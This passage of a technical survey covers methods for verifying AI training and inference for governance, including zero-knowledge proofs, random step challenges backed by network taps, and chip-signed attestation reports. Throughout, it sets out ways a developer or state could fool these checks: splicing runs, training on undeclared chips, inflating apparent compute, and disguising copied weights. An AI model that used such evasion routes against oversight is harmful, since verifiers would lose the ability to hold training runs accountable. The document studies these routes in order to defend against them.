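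A more basic problem is that the proof then covers a different computation from the one the GPU ran. Liang and colleagues, for example, prove results for a whole-number copy of the weights. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point model with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's top choice at every token. The mismatches came from the difference in arithmetic, not from a swapped model. Song concludes that an honest provider running ordinary software would sometimes be unable to produce a proof.

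A fixed-point version of a long training run would diverge from the original, just as runs on different GPUs do, and end with weights that the developer never used. A proof of that version would provide little evidence about the model in the data centre.

The developer can avoid the mismatch by using the same fixed-point arithmetic for training itself. The proof then describes the real run, but the developer gives up the number formats its chips and software are designed for. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that fixed-point arithmetic and simplified functions raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2 to 3 percent in fine-tuning tests. That increase may be acceptable for a small adjustment to an existing model, but the result does not show that a developer could pre-train a frontier model this way.

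Another possibility is to prove each step separately, starting from the GPU's own checkpoint, and allow a small mismatch at the end. This limits the drift to one step but brings back the tolerance that a dishonest prover can exploit in replay. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would avoid both the drift and the tolerance by proving the floating-point operations themselves.

### Proofs of training so far

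Researchers began with very small models. In 2023 Garg and colleagues built a proof of training for logistic regression, a statistical method with a single layer of weights. According to Liang and colleagues, this proof covers the full claim that a committed model came from running a declared algorithm on a committed dataset. A system called zkDL then extended proofs to training deep neural networks, using techniques that exploit the regular structure of their layers.

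Kaizen, from 2024, proves that gradient descent was carried out correctly, including the backward pass. Liang and colleagues put its proving time at about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers. At that speed, proving a million steps would take more than 28 years on the same equipment, and VGG-11 is far smaller than any current language model. They also cite a proof of privacy-protecting training that took around 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

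Later systems handle language models by proving only fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable weights instead of about 16.8 million. Training therefore computes far fewer weight gradients and updates far fewer weights.

Akgül and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step with 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. At these speeds, proving 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. Their system merges the steps into a final proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The proof covers the AdamW optimizer and the choice of data for each batch, and it can enforce quotas on data from different sources.

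These figures need independent confirmation. The paper is a preprint, and its review of earlier research includes work on Wi-Fi gesture recognition and handwriting identification, which have little to do with proofs of training.

VeriLoRA, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, takes about 250 seconds to prove each fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights. A run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days to prove. That might suit a company that adapts a model for a hospital or a bank, but the proof doesn't cover the original model's training.

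In October 2026, zkLLMPoT took a different approach. The last three letters of its name stand for "proof of training", but the system does not prove any part of the training process. It proves how well a finished checkpoint performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on new text, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The prover commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor chooses the texts for the test.
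4. The prover runs the committed model on them and proves that the result is correct.

The prover commits to the model before it sees the texts, so it can't adjust the model to suit them. The proof covers only the forward pass and the calculation of the result, and leaves out the backward pass, the optimizer and the training data. The computation needed for the proof therefore doesn't depend on how long the training took. For a model with 13 billion weights, Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds. They calculated this figure by adding up the times for the operations they tested, not by proving the complete model.

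Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, or show that a checkpoint is better than an earlier one. It cannot show whether the developer used 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model, or whether the run included reinforcement learning.

*ZKPROV* (2025) also saves computation by leaving the training steps out of the proof. It links a model's answers to datasets that an authority has approved, and added no more than 1.8 seconds of cryptographic work in tests on several sizes of Llama model. Like zkLLMPoT, it keeps this overhead low by proving a narrower claim than a training verifier would usually want to check.

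### How proofs of inference became cheaper

Proofs of inference have improved much faster. The table gives reported results for several systems. The results are not directly comparable because the models, hardware and amount of text differ.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 3,652 seconds on 128 virtual processors |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds on one A100 |
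| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens |
| Attestable (2026) | A different model | 53 to 77 tokens per second |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 |

Song collected the figures for ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues report a 185-fold speedup over ZKML for their own system. The figures for VerInf and Attestable come from Anthropic's report, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Attestable's result is harder to check because the company has not published its code.

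Another company, Lagrange, says its DeepProve was the first system to prove a language model's complete inference, not just isolated layers. It began with GPT-2 in 2025 and later added Gemma 3, a newer model from Google.

Anthropic reports that FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast as VerInf on the same model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The primary source is a technical report by Rinberg, Allain, Chiesa and colleagues, *FlashProve: an open-source library for provable inference*. The report has not been peer reviewed, but anyone can inspect the code.

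FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to the model's weights before it answers any requests, and then uses that commitment for about 16 million requests. A proof for 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes. The model is a mixture of experts, so only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights are active for any one token, and the prover loads them one layer at a time.

FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for running language models, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The comparison covers only prefill, the stage in which a model processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, and leaves out the slower stage in which it writes new tokens one at a time. The ratio therefore does not apply to serving a whole conversation. It is a better guide to training, because the forward pass in training also processes whole texts in parallel.

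The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens, works only for mixture-of-experts models, and requires integer arithmetic and a fixed rule for choosing each token. It hides the weights but reveals the model's architecture. Infobae also reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

At the AViD workshop in May 2026, however, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers had narrowed the gap between proving and running a model over the previous two years. *AViD Workshop 2026* calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years. Groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab also discussed using such proofs to show how much compute a training run had used.

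### What carries over from inference to training

The backward pass consists largely of operations that inference provers already handle. If a layer calculates Y = XW from its inputs X and weights W, the backward pass receives the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, written G, and calculates two more products:

gradient for the weights = XᵀG

gradient for the inputs = GWᵀ

The raised T swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The same random checks work for these products, so faster proofs of matrix multiplication would also speed up proofs of training. The gradient for a batch is a sum over its examples, so the prover can also divide a large batch among many machines.

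A proof of training must cover much more computation, however. Each product in the forward pass leads to two in the backward pass, so a training step has about three times as many multiplications as inference on the same text. The backward pass also uses intermediate results from the forward pass, and the proof must show that both passes use the same ones. Training texts are usually longer than FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, and the work in standard attention grows with the square of the text's length.

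The optimizer has no counterpart in inference. Adam uses its two running averages, m for the gradient and v for its square, to update each weight by roughly

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A finite field has no cheap operation for a rounded square root. The prover can supply the root q and show that q² ≤ v < (q + 1)². For v = 50, it would supply 7, because 49 ≤ 50 < 64. The check is simple, but in full training the prover must repeat it, along with a division, for every weight at every step. LoRA avoids most of this cost because nearly all the weights stay fixed.

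Fixed weights also explain much of FlashProve's efficiency. A provider can commit to a finished model once and reuse that commitment for millions of requests, whereas training changes the weights at every step. Repeating FlashProve's 39-minute preparation for each of a million steps would take about 74 years on one such machine. With some kinds of commitment, the prover could combine a commitment to the old weights with one to the update. But in full training, the update contains as many numbers as the model, so the prover would still have to commit to hundreds of billions of values at each step.

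Spreading the proving over more machines would finish the proof sooner but wouldn't lower its total cost. Even if a prover matched FlashProve's ratio for every operation in training, proving the whole run would cost about 72 times as much as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose proving only randomly chosen steps.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the prover has numbers that fit the declared computation, but, like a matching replay, it does not show where or when the computation took place. Song makes the same point about inference and adds that a provider gains nothing by reconstructing a correct computation afterwards, because this takes at least as much work as doing it honestly.

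That argument works for a company trying to save money, but not for a state trying to hide a training run. The state could train a permitted model on undeclared chips, train a forbidden one in the declared data centre, and submit a valid proof for the permitted model. To link the proof to the data centre, the verifier needs evidence such as data from network taps or snapshots from the chips.

A proof can also make the amount of computation look larger than it was. Song cites the Hollow-LLM attack by Gong, Liu and Li, who showed that a model with a large public architecture may contain zeros or simple patterns that make most of its calculations trivial. The output does come from the committed weights, but a provider can compute it with much less work than the architecture suggests. A training prover could overstate its compute in this way, much as it could by including unnecessary calculations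 in a replay. The verifier would need further conditions on the weights or the program to rule this out.

Deceptive training code that copies finished weights out of its supposed data would also pass verification, just as it would in a replay. The verifier could prevent this by requiring a public program with the structure of ordinary training, but the developer would have to reveal its architecture and training method, which it may want to protect almost as much as the weights.

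The data cause a similar difficulty, because a commitment fixes the contents of a dataset but the label on it may be false. Akgül and colleagues' system can prove that a run stayed within its quotas for sources and licences, but it relies on the labels in the prover's own list. If someone has listed stolen medical records as licensed textbooks, the proof will count them as licensed textbooks. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for tools that fetch data from the internet. These tools can show that information came from a particular website, but not that the information is correct.

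A zero-knowledge proof hides the training text from the verifier, whereas in a replay the verifier's software could examine it inside the secure environment. The two sides could agree on a program that searches for forbidden material, and the prover could prove that every example had passed. This would require more computation, and the result would be only as reliable as the search program. Alternatively, a trusted publisher could sign the dataset, and the prover could show that it had used the signed version. The verifier would then have to trust the publisher's description of the dataset.

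Finally, the mathematics protects the verifier only if the software implements it correctly. One missing equation could let a prover choose a number that the computation should have determined. FlashProve's team proved the main security properties of its protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and also used Lean to write a slow reference verifier. The faster C++ verifier agreed with it in every test but has no formal guarantee. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Rival states can at least have their own experts check part of what they would otherwise have to trust, by reading the code and writing their own verifiers.

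## Zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen steps

Proving every step of a frontier run would take many times as much compute as the run itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the compute needed by combining proofs with replay. The verifier challenges randomly chosen steps, and the prover reruns each one on its own hardware and proves in zero knowledge that sampled results are correct. The proof should be about 200 kilobytes long and take a laptop milliseconds to check. The two sides therefore don't need a trusted cluster to hold the prover's secrets, but they do need a network tap.

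### How a challenge works

Before training, the prover commits to its data, its starting weights and a specification of one training step. The specification lists every operation, with the matrix sizes, the number formats, the order of additions, the communication between chips and the random seeds. During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays per layer at every step: the layer's input and output, and four arrays from the attention operation.

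Suppose the verifier challenges a layer that multiplies its input X by the weights W to get Y, then sends Y to another server:

1. After the prover has published its hashes, the verifier picks a step, a layer and random entries of Y.
2. The prover loads the weights for that step and repeats the calculation.
3. For the entry in row i and column j, the prover gives a checking program row i of X, column j of W and the entry itself. It adds the hashes that link them to the published Merkle roots.
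4. The program multiplies and adds the numbers in the declared order and confirms that the result equals the entry.
5. The program also confirms that the same number appears in the right place in the traffic that the tap fingerprinted.

The checking program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves a program ran correctly on hidden inputs. The program is public, but its inputs, including the specification, stay secret. The verifier learns only the model's number of layers and approximate size.

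The specification may use only a fixed list of standard operations, and the checking program rejects anything else. The verifier therefore does not have to read the prover's code, and the prover can less easily disguise code that copies finished weights out of the supposed training data. However, a developer who invents a new operation can't use it until the checking program supports it.

The prover must also keep the weights from each step that the verifier might challenge. For a model with 405 billion weights, saving them for the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes in a 16-bit format. Proving an update also requires the optimizer's running averages, and 100 full checkpoints would take about 490 terabytes.

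To answer a challenge about an older step, the prover needs either a much larger archive or a replay from an earlier checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version that divides the run into windows, each with its own sealed random seed. The prover answers each window's challenges before deleting that window's records. If it can't produce a record, it fails, and the verifier does not draw a replacement step.

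### What 4,605 random entries can show

Freivalds' test, which checks a whole matrix product C = AB by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a random vector r, does not work here. In floating-point arithmetic, the two calculations round at different points, so they can give different results even when C is exactly what the GPU should have produced. The test would therefore reject honest provers.

The verifier therefore checks individual entries. By the same formula as in replay, if 1 percent of the entries are wrong, 4,605 random checks miss all of them with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. One of the matrix products in a model the size of Llama 3.1 has about 33.6 million entries for a text of 2,048 tokens. Checking 4,605 of them takes about 7,300 times less work than checking them all.

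The very small figure applies only to errors that affect at least 1 percent of one array. The verifier would need 46,052 checks to detect errors in 0.1 percent of the entries with the same certainty. With 4,605 checks, a single wrong entry among 33.6 million would go undetected more than 99.9 percent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan only 500 checks for the output of attention, because each one involves a calculation over the whole text. Errors in 1 percent of that array would go undetected about 0.7 percent of the time.

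The verifier also has to sample a false step to detect cheating. If 1 percent of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 steps misses them all with probability 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If only one step in a run of 100,000 is false, the same sample has a 1 percent chance of including it. A prover that splices two runs together may need only one false step, so the design shares replay's main weakness.

### Checking rounding with whole numbers

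A proof system works with whole numbers, and a floating-point number consists of three of them: a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a significand that holds the digits. In typical training, GPUs multiply numbers in the 16-bit format BF16 and add the products in the 32-bit format FP32.

The multiplication needs no rounding, but the addition does. A BF16 significand has 8 binary digits, so the product of two has at most 16, and FP32 has room for 24. *DTX* (2026), a design for a training chip, also relies on the multiplication being exact.

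Suppose a machine keeps four binary digits. Between 64 and 127, it can then store only multiples of 8. If it adds 104 and 11, it must round the exact sum, 115, to 112. The prover supplies the quotient 14 and the remainder 3, and shows that

115 = 14 × 8 + 3

The proof must also show that the quotient has exactly four binary digits (8 to 15) and that the remainder lies between −4 and 4. If the remainder is exactly −4 or 4, the quotient must be even, the usual rule for ties. Only one answer meets all these conditions, so the prover has no margin of error to exploit.

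Fixed-point arithmetic also requires proofs of division, but it uses one scale chosen in advance. In floating-point arithmetic, the scale depends on the size of each result, so the proof has to establish it every time. Each floating-point addition also starts from the rounded result of the previous one, so the program must go through a sum term by term. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and the addition that follows it require about 90 constraints (equations in the proof system), with a plausible range of 50 to 150. They have not yet measured the number.

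The rules also have to match the chip. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) describes FP32 addition as a convention that NVIDIA's and Google's chips share, but notes that their results are not otherwise bit-identical. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would write separate rules for each type of chip. Nobody yet knows how many tests it would take to confirm that such rules describe a chip correctly. If the rules left out a quirk of the hardware, an honest prover could not produce a valid proof.

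### Proofs at the start, during the run and for limits

The design uses three types of proof. One of them, the genesis proof, ties the commitments to a real calculation before the main run begins. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The prover trains on them for one full step from the committed starting weights, then proves that it followed the specification. Because the prover learns the examples only after making its commitments, it cannot prepare the result in advance.

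The prover produces step proofs in response to challenges during or after the run. A step proof can cover a single operation, the forward or backward half of one layer, several consecutive layers, or a full step. The estimated cost ranges from $12 for one operation to about $14,000 for a full step.

An ex-ante attestation adds a limit that the prover declares before training. For compute, each step proof carries a running total:

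F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step

F(t) ≤ F_max

F_step is the compute for one step, calculated from the specification, and F_max is the public limit. Most steps never receive a proof, so their total compute depends on the number of steps in the prover's published record. The verifier can compare that number with the number the tap observed.

A prover that wants to understate its compute could secretly train a larger model, run more steps or use more data. The starting weights of a wider model would not fit the declared shape, and extra layers would produce gradients that don't match the specification. Extra steps would appear in the tap's count. If the prover used α times the declared amount of data, Q random checks of the inputs would expose it with probability

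P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks give a 99 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the data, and 49 checks give the same chance of detecting a 10 percent increase. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit this way would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

However, the basic design doesn't prove that the starting weights were random, so a prover could train a model in secret, commit to it as the starting point and count only the steps that follow. The researchers list a check on the origin of the starting weights as a later upgrade. Until that check exists, the verifier would need a separate rule, such as Shavit's requirement that the starting weights come from a known random generator.

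Attestations could also state that a run contained no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier would flag less than a certain share of the data. Checking these claims requires more samples, because a violation may be less obvious than a larger model or an extra step.

### Measured costs of floating-point and integer proofs

The strongest evidence on how long floating-point proofs take comes from work on inference. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) compares floating-point and integer proofs for one of the 48 blocks of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with about 14 billion weights. The paper estimates that a floating-point proof of just the block's seven main matrix products would take 33.87 hours for a single token. The integer version took 95.46 seconds, making it nearly 1,300 times faster.

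They measured the integer time directly but extrapolated the floating-point time from eight output columns of each product. These times correspond to proving about 2,200 to 2,600 multiply-adds per second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second, or about 11,000 multiply-adds at 90 constraints each. At the slower rate, a proof that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to take seven hours would take about 30 to 36. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different proof systems and machines.

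The estimate of 33.87 hours shows why they cannot prove everything, but it does not rule out their design, which saves time by checking only a sample of entries.

Integer proofs take less computation because they can use sum-check, but the integer model may behave differently from the original. In Qwen2.5-7B, Yoon and colleagues found a normalization step whose inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,000. A table with 65,536 entries covered this range in steps of almost 1, so 66 percent of the inputs rounded to zero. Using tables of this size throughout the model raised the model's perplexity about 1,500-fold. Using larger tables for the normalization steps alone fixed the problem. A proof for the inaccurate model would still have been valid, because it shows only that the prover carried out the declared arithmetic.

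*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) avoids any mismatch by requiring the provider to run the integer model. It defines every rounding step exactly, including those in attention and in the choice of the next token. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove a calculation over 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. On a standard text, the integer model's most likely next token matched that of the 16-bit original at 86.3 percent of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3 percent higher.

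Sable proves only inference, and its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof exposes small random pieces of encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would suffice to reconstruct the whole model. He therefore intends Sable for models with public weights until he can add a layer that hides the weights.

Sable is good evidence that exact rounding can be proved for a large model when engineers design the arithmetic for that purpose. To get the same advantage in training, a developer would have to train in integers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that training with 8-bit integers and 32-bit sums would make Freivalds' test usable again, but no frontier developer pre-trains entirely this way. They also see promise in newer versions of sum-check that tolerate small rounding errors. If these worked for training, they could reduce the main computational overhead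 of proving by a factor of 10 to 100.

### Which figures are estimates

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their design to add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training. The table shows how they arrived at this and their other main figures.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
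| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for an optimised program |
| Constraints per multiply-add | about 90 | Estimate |
| Proving speed per GPU | 1 million constraints per second | Assumption based on a general-purpose proof system |
| Proof of one full step | about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from the estimated constraints and proving speed |
| Time until a proof of concept | about 36 months | Projection |

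Only the slowdown from deterministic training was measured directly, and that measurement excludes the communication within a server that large runs usually need. The researchers give a slowdown of 1.6 to 3.3 percent for an unoptimised hashing program, but they have not yet tested hashing under realistic training conditions.

The 2 to 10 percent figure also excludes the proofs. For a $100 million run, the researchers suggest a mix of challenges that would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 percent of the run's cost. This mix contains 10,000 checks of single operations but only ten proofs of full steps. A thousand full-step proofs would cost about $14 million, so the suggested mix would not achieve the detection rate calculated for a thousand fully checked steps.

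A full-step proof may also take more computation than they estimate. In their calculation, each weight's gradient is a sum over 2,048 tokens. But a batch of 16 million tokens contains about 7,800 pieces of that size, and the final gradient sums contributions from all of them. The verifier would have to sample among these pieces as well, or the prover would have to prove much longer sums.

The 36-month estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The most urgent include writing a faster deterministic program for attention and finding a fixed way to match network traffic to the arrays it carries. The researchers compare this with an estimated six to ten years for special verification chips, but neither estimate comes from a completed project.

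### The missing proof of a backward pass

The greatest technical risk is in proving the backward pass (backpropagation). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of it for a model with a million weights or more. Taken literally, this claim conflicts with their own survey, which cites zkDL, which proves training steps for image networks with tens of millions of weights, and VeriLoRA, which proves fine-tuning steps for a language model with 13 billion.

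Their more detailed statement of the problem removes the contradiction. Both earlier systems use fixed-point numbers, and VeriLoRA updates only the small matrices added to the model. There is still no proof for a whole language model in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. A successful proof would need to cover a transformer (the standard type of language model) with at least a million weights and match the GPU's gradients bit for bit.

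The earlier systems show that a proof can link a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. They provide much less evidence that it can also reproduce all the rounding with acceptable overhead. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have rules for the individual operations, but nobody has combined them into a complete backward pass at that scale. They say they would have to redesign the protocol if a fundamental obstacle emerged.

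### Training that the design does not cover

The current design covers only dense pre-training, while many frontier models are mixtures of experts. For those, the prover would have to commit at every step to which experts process each token and prove that this routing is correct, including how ties were broken. The routing also changes what each server sends over the network, which makes the traffic harder to interpret. The amount of computation to prove is a smaller problem because it depends mainly on the weights each token uses.

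For reinforcement learning, the specification would have to fix the random seeds so that the prover could recreate each answer the model trained on. The proof would have to cover both the answers and their scores. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with maths and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can score an answer. If another model gives the scores, the verifier would also need evidence about how the prover trained that model.

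The design assumes that the verifier can observe every connection between servers. This may not hold for runs spread over several data centres, because different companies or authorities may control parts of a long-distance link. The researchers have also not yet worked out how to combine observations from several sites.

The tap also cannot capture traffic between chips in the same server, including the partial results they exchange when they split a matrix multiplication.

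### Why a proof still needs a tap

Like any valid proof, a step proof does not show where the work took place, and the prover supplies all the hashes in the published record. The tap links that record to the declared machines by fingerprinting the traffic between them.

The prover uses the hash function Poseidon, which takes about 75 constraints per basic operation inside a proof. Poseidon is too slow on ordinary network hardware, so the tap uses SHA-256, which takes about 7,500. The proof then has to show that both hashes cover the same number.

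Matching the two is hard because NVIDIA's communication library has no fixed public layout for the data it sends. The cables may also carry partial sums instead of complete arrays. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using a modified version of the library, adding software that records the traffic in a standard form, or asking NVIDIA to support a fixed layout.

The tap must be genuine. Its fingerprints use a secret key so that the verifier can't test guesses about the traffic, but in the basic design only the prover and the tap hold that key. The security analysis does not cover a tap that is compromised or colludes with the prover, so inspectors would still have to check the tap and its cabling, as in Cankaya's design. They would not need access to the weights, the data or a replay cluster.

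Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a version without a separate tap, in which programmable network cards sign reports of the traffic they carry. Developers could add these cards to existing data centres sooner than taps, but the verifier would have to trust the card's maker and firmware. The researchers consider this version weaker against a well-resourced state and want physical taps everywhere in the long term. For traffic inside a server, they suggest that the GPU's own trusted execution environment might produce the hashes, but NVIDIA's current version lacks the necessary interface and is too slow.

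## Trusted execution: signed reports from the chip

With trusted execution, the chip produces evidence during training by signing a report of the software it runs. Nobody has to repeat the training or prove it mathematically, but the verifier has to trust the chip and the companies behind it.

### From a key in the chip to a checked report

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a study written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the procedure, called remote attestation. In outline, it works as follows:

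1. During manufacture, the vendor places a unique secret key in the chip. The vendor also issues certificates that link the chip's signing keys to the vendor's own published key.
2. When the machine starts, each piece of software hashes the next one before running it. The firmware comes first, then the program that loads the operating system, then the operating system and the application.
3. The chip combines these hashes in a protected register.
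4. The verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number, the value in the register and the firmware version.
5. The verifier follows the certificates from the signature back to the vendor's published key. It then compares the register with the value it expects for the approved software.

Each new piece of software s changes the register R to

R_new = H( R_old ‖ H(s) )

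where H is again a hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. If the machine runs an altered operating system, the final value will be wrong, and no program that starts later can correct it. The random number prevents the prover from sending an old report from a time when the machine was running approved software. The verifier needs the firmware version because a chip with a known flaw might sign a false report.

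A matching hash is useful only if the verifier knows what the software does. The verifier therefore has to compile the source code itself, with the same tools and libraries, and get exactly the same file. Gloria Z notes that few software projects can be reproduced this way yet.

The register also has to cover everything that affects the program's behaviour. For example, a start-up option might switch off logging without changing the program's hash. According to Gloria Z, omissions of this kind featured heavily in an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service by the security company Trail of Bits. An attacker who takes control of the operating system after start-up could also replace files without changing the register.

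### Turning a software report into a training claim

The signed report shows which program started, but not which data it used or which weights it produced, so the program has to record those itself. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a prototype that does this on one H100 by hashing the dataset and the model inside the trusted environment and tying the hashes to the signed report. In a test that trained GPT-2 on a collection of books, producing the attestation took about one second. The total overhead was 0.014 percent in one set of measurements and 5.61 percent in another.

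A frontier run would need a log that covers thousands of chips. For each segment, the program on every server could record hashes of the starting checkpoint, the data batches and the final checkpoint, along with the number of steps. It would sign the entry with a key that only the measured program can use. A Merkle root could combine the entries from all the servers. If the run used 16,384 GPUs in servers of eight, the verifier would receive start-up reports from every GPU and at least 2,048 CPUs. An ordinary computer can check that many signatures in seconds.

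The verifier would then confirm that each segment starts from the checkpoint the previous one produced, going back to the random starting weights. This would expose a splice between two runs, which random replay usually misses. A checkpoint from an undeclared run would have no log entry showing how it was produced, so the chain would break there. The servers would also have to refuse data from any machine that had not passed attestation, because such a machine could send them false gradients.

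The log covers only work inside the measured program. A server's hypervisor, the software that divides it into virtual machines, could start a second isolated environment for undeclared work, and neither environment could detect the other. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. Diverting 1 percent of this capacity would be enough to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 100 days. To rule this out, the verifier would need other evidence, such as measurements of power use and network traffic or the memory tests that Amodo is developing.

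As in replay, the declared program might copy finished weights out of its supposed training data, and the chip would correctly attest that this program ran. A prover that wants to keep its code secret could run it under a public supervising program that applies structural tests like those Baker and colleagues propose for replay. The verifier would then have to examine only the supervising program, but would rely on its tests to catch any deception in the hidden code.

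### Why rounding differences do not matter

Nobody recomputes the run, so the prover doesn't need deterministic training. The log contains a hash of the weights the GPUs produced, whatever order they added numbers in. The prover could also log reinforcement learning as it happens, including the model's answers and their scores, although many short-lived programs would make the approved software harder to examine.

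Rounding matters again if only the CPU has a trusted environment, as in many older data centres. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes keeping the model and the optimizer in the CPU's trusted environment, which sends the heavy gradient calculations to an untrusted GPU and recomputes a random sample of the results. The CPU and the GPU may round differently, so the check has to fix the order of the additions or allow a tolerance, as in replay.

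### Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

Nvidia calls its version of trusted execution "confidential computing" and introduced it with the H100. The GPU cannot provide it alone, because the driver that controls the GPU runs on the CPU. The CPU therefore needs its own trusted environment, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which shields a whole virtual machine from the server's owner. The CPU and GPU each produce a signed report, and they encrypt the data that passes between them.

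*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 encrypts neither its own main memory nor NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in the same server. H100s therefore have to send data through the CPU to exchange it securely. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts both main memory and NVLink.

The change matters for training because large models need many GPUs. Tests on eight B200s in June 2026 showed that confidential computing now works across several GPUs, at least within one server. Two months earlier, Ansari (2026) had written in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that it did not yet do so.

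### Measured slowdowns

Those tests come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* by Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai. They ran each job with and without confidential computing, using the same server and disks. An earlier paper, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), found far larger slowdowns.

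| GPUs | Training test | Time per step, compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| 8 B200s (2026) | Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 1.13 times |
| 8 B200s (2026) | Same model, 8-bit | 1.24 times |
| 8 B200s (2026) | Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | 1.11 times |
| 8 GPUs, emulated encryption (2025) | Average of several small models | about 16 times |
| 4 GPUs, emulated encryption (2025) | Average of several small models | 8.68 times |
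| 4 GPUs, emulated encryption (2025) | GPT-2 XL, standard settings | 41.6 times |
| 4 GPUs, emulated encryption (2025) | GPT-2 XL, larger transfers | 3.03 times |

On the B200s, the slowdown came entirely from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchanged, and the matrix multiplications ran at full speed. Asad and Grunseid report that operations the GPUs carry out together, such as adding up gradients, slowed by about 10 percent, but their figures for adding up gradients, 156 gigabytes per second instead of 185, imply nearly 16 percent. With 8-bit numbers, the GPUs spent less time on arithmetic but exchanged as much data as before, so encryption took up a larger share of each step.

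The older results are a poor guide to current hardware. Nvidia had not released the necessary driver for several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary processors. In their setup, n GPUs that exchange gradients k times per step need

4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption and authentication operations. GPT-2 XL exchanges gradients 142 times per step, which gives 1,704 operations on four GPUs and 3,976 on eight. Sending fewer, larger batches of gradients removed most of the slowdown. The researchers also trained this model on only one example per GPU at a time, which leaves little computation to set against the communication. When they split the weights between two GPUs instead of giving each a full copy, training took only 21 percent longer.

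The newest single-GPU measurements, by Asad and Grunseid, cover only inference. With the best software settings, a B200 lost less than 1 percent of its speed. With unmodified software, it lost up to 39 percent, because it had to wait while the server copied each new token through an encrypted channel. Training doesn't have to send tokens back this way, so it would probably slow down only a little on one GPU, but they did not test this. Encrypting input data can also take time. In Lee and colleagues' tests with two GPUs, encrypting images on the CPU took 6.2 and 8.6 percent of the running time for two image classifiers.

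### Training across many servers

Both studies tested at most eight GPUs, while Llama 3.1 was trained on 16,384. No one has yet measured the overhead of confidential computing on a run of that size, and there are reasons to expect new bottlenecks.

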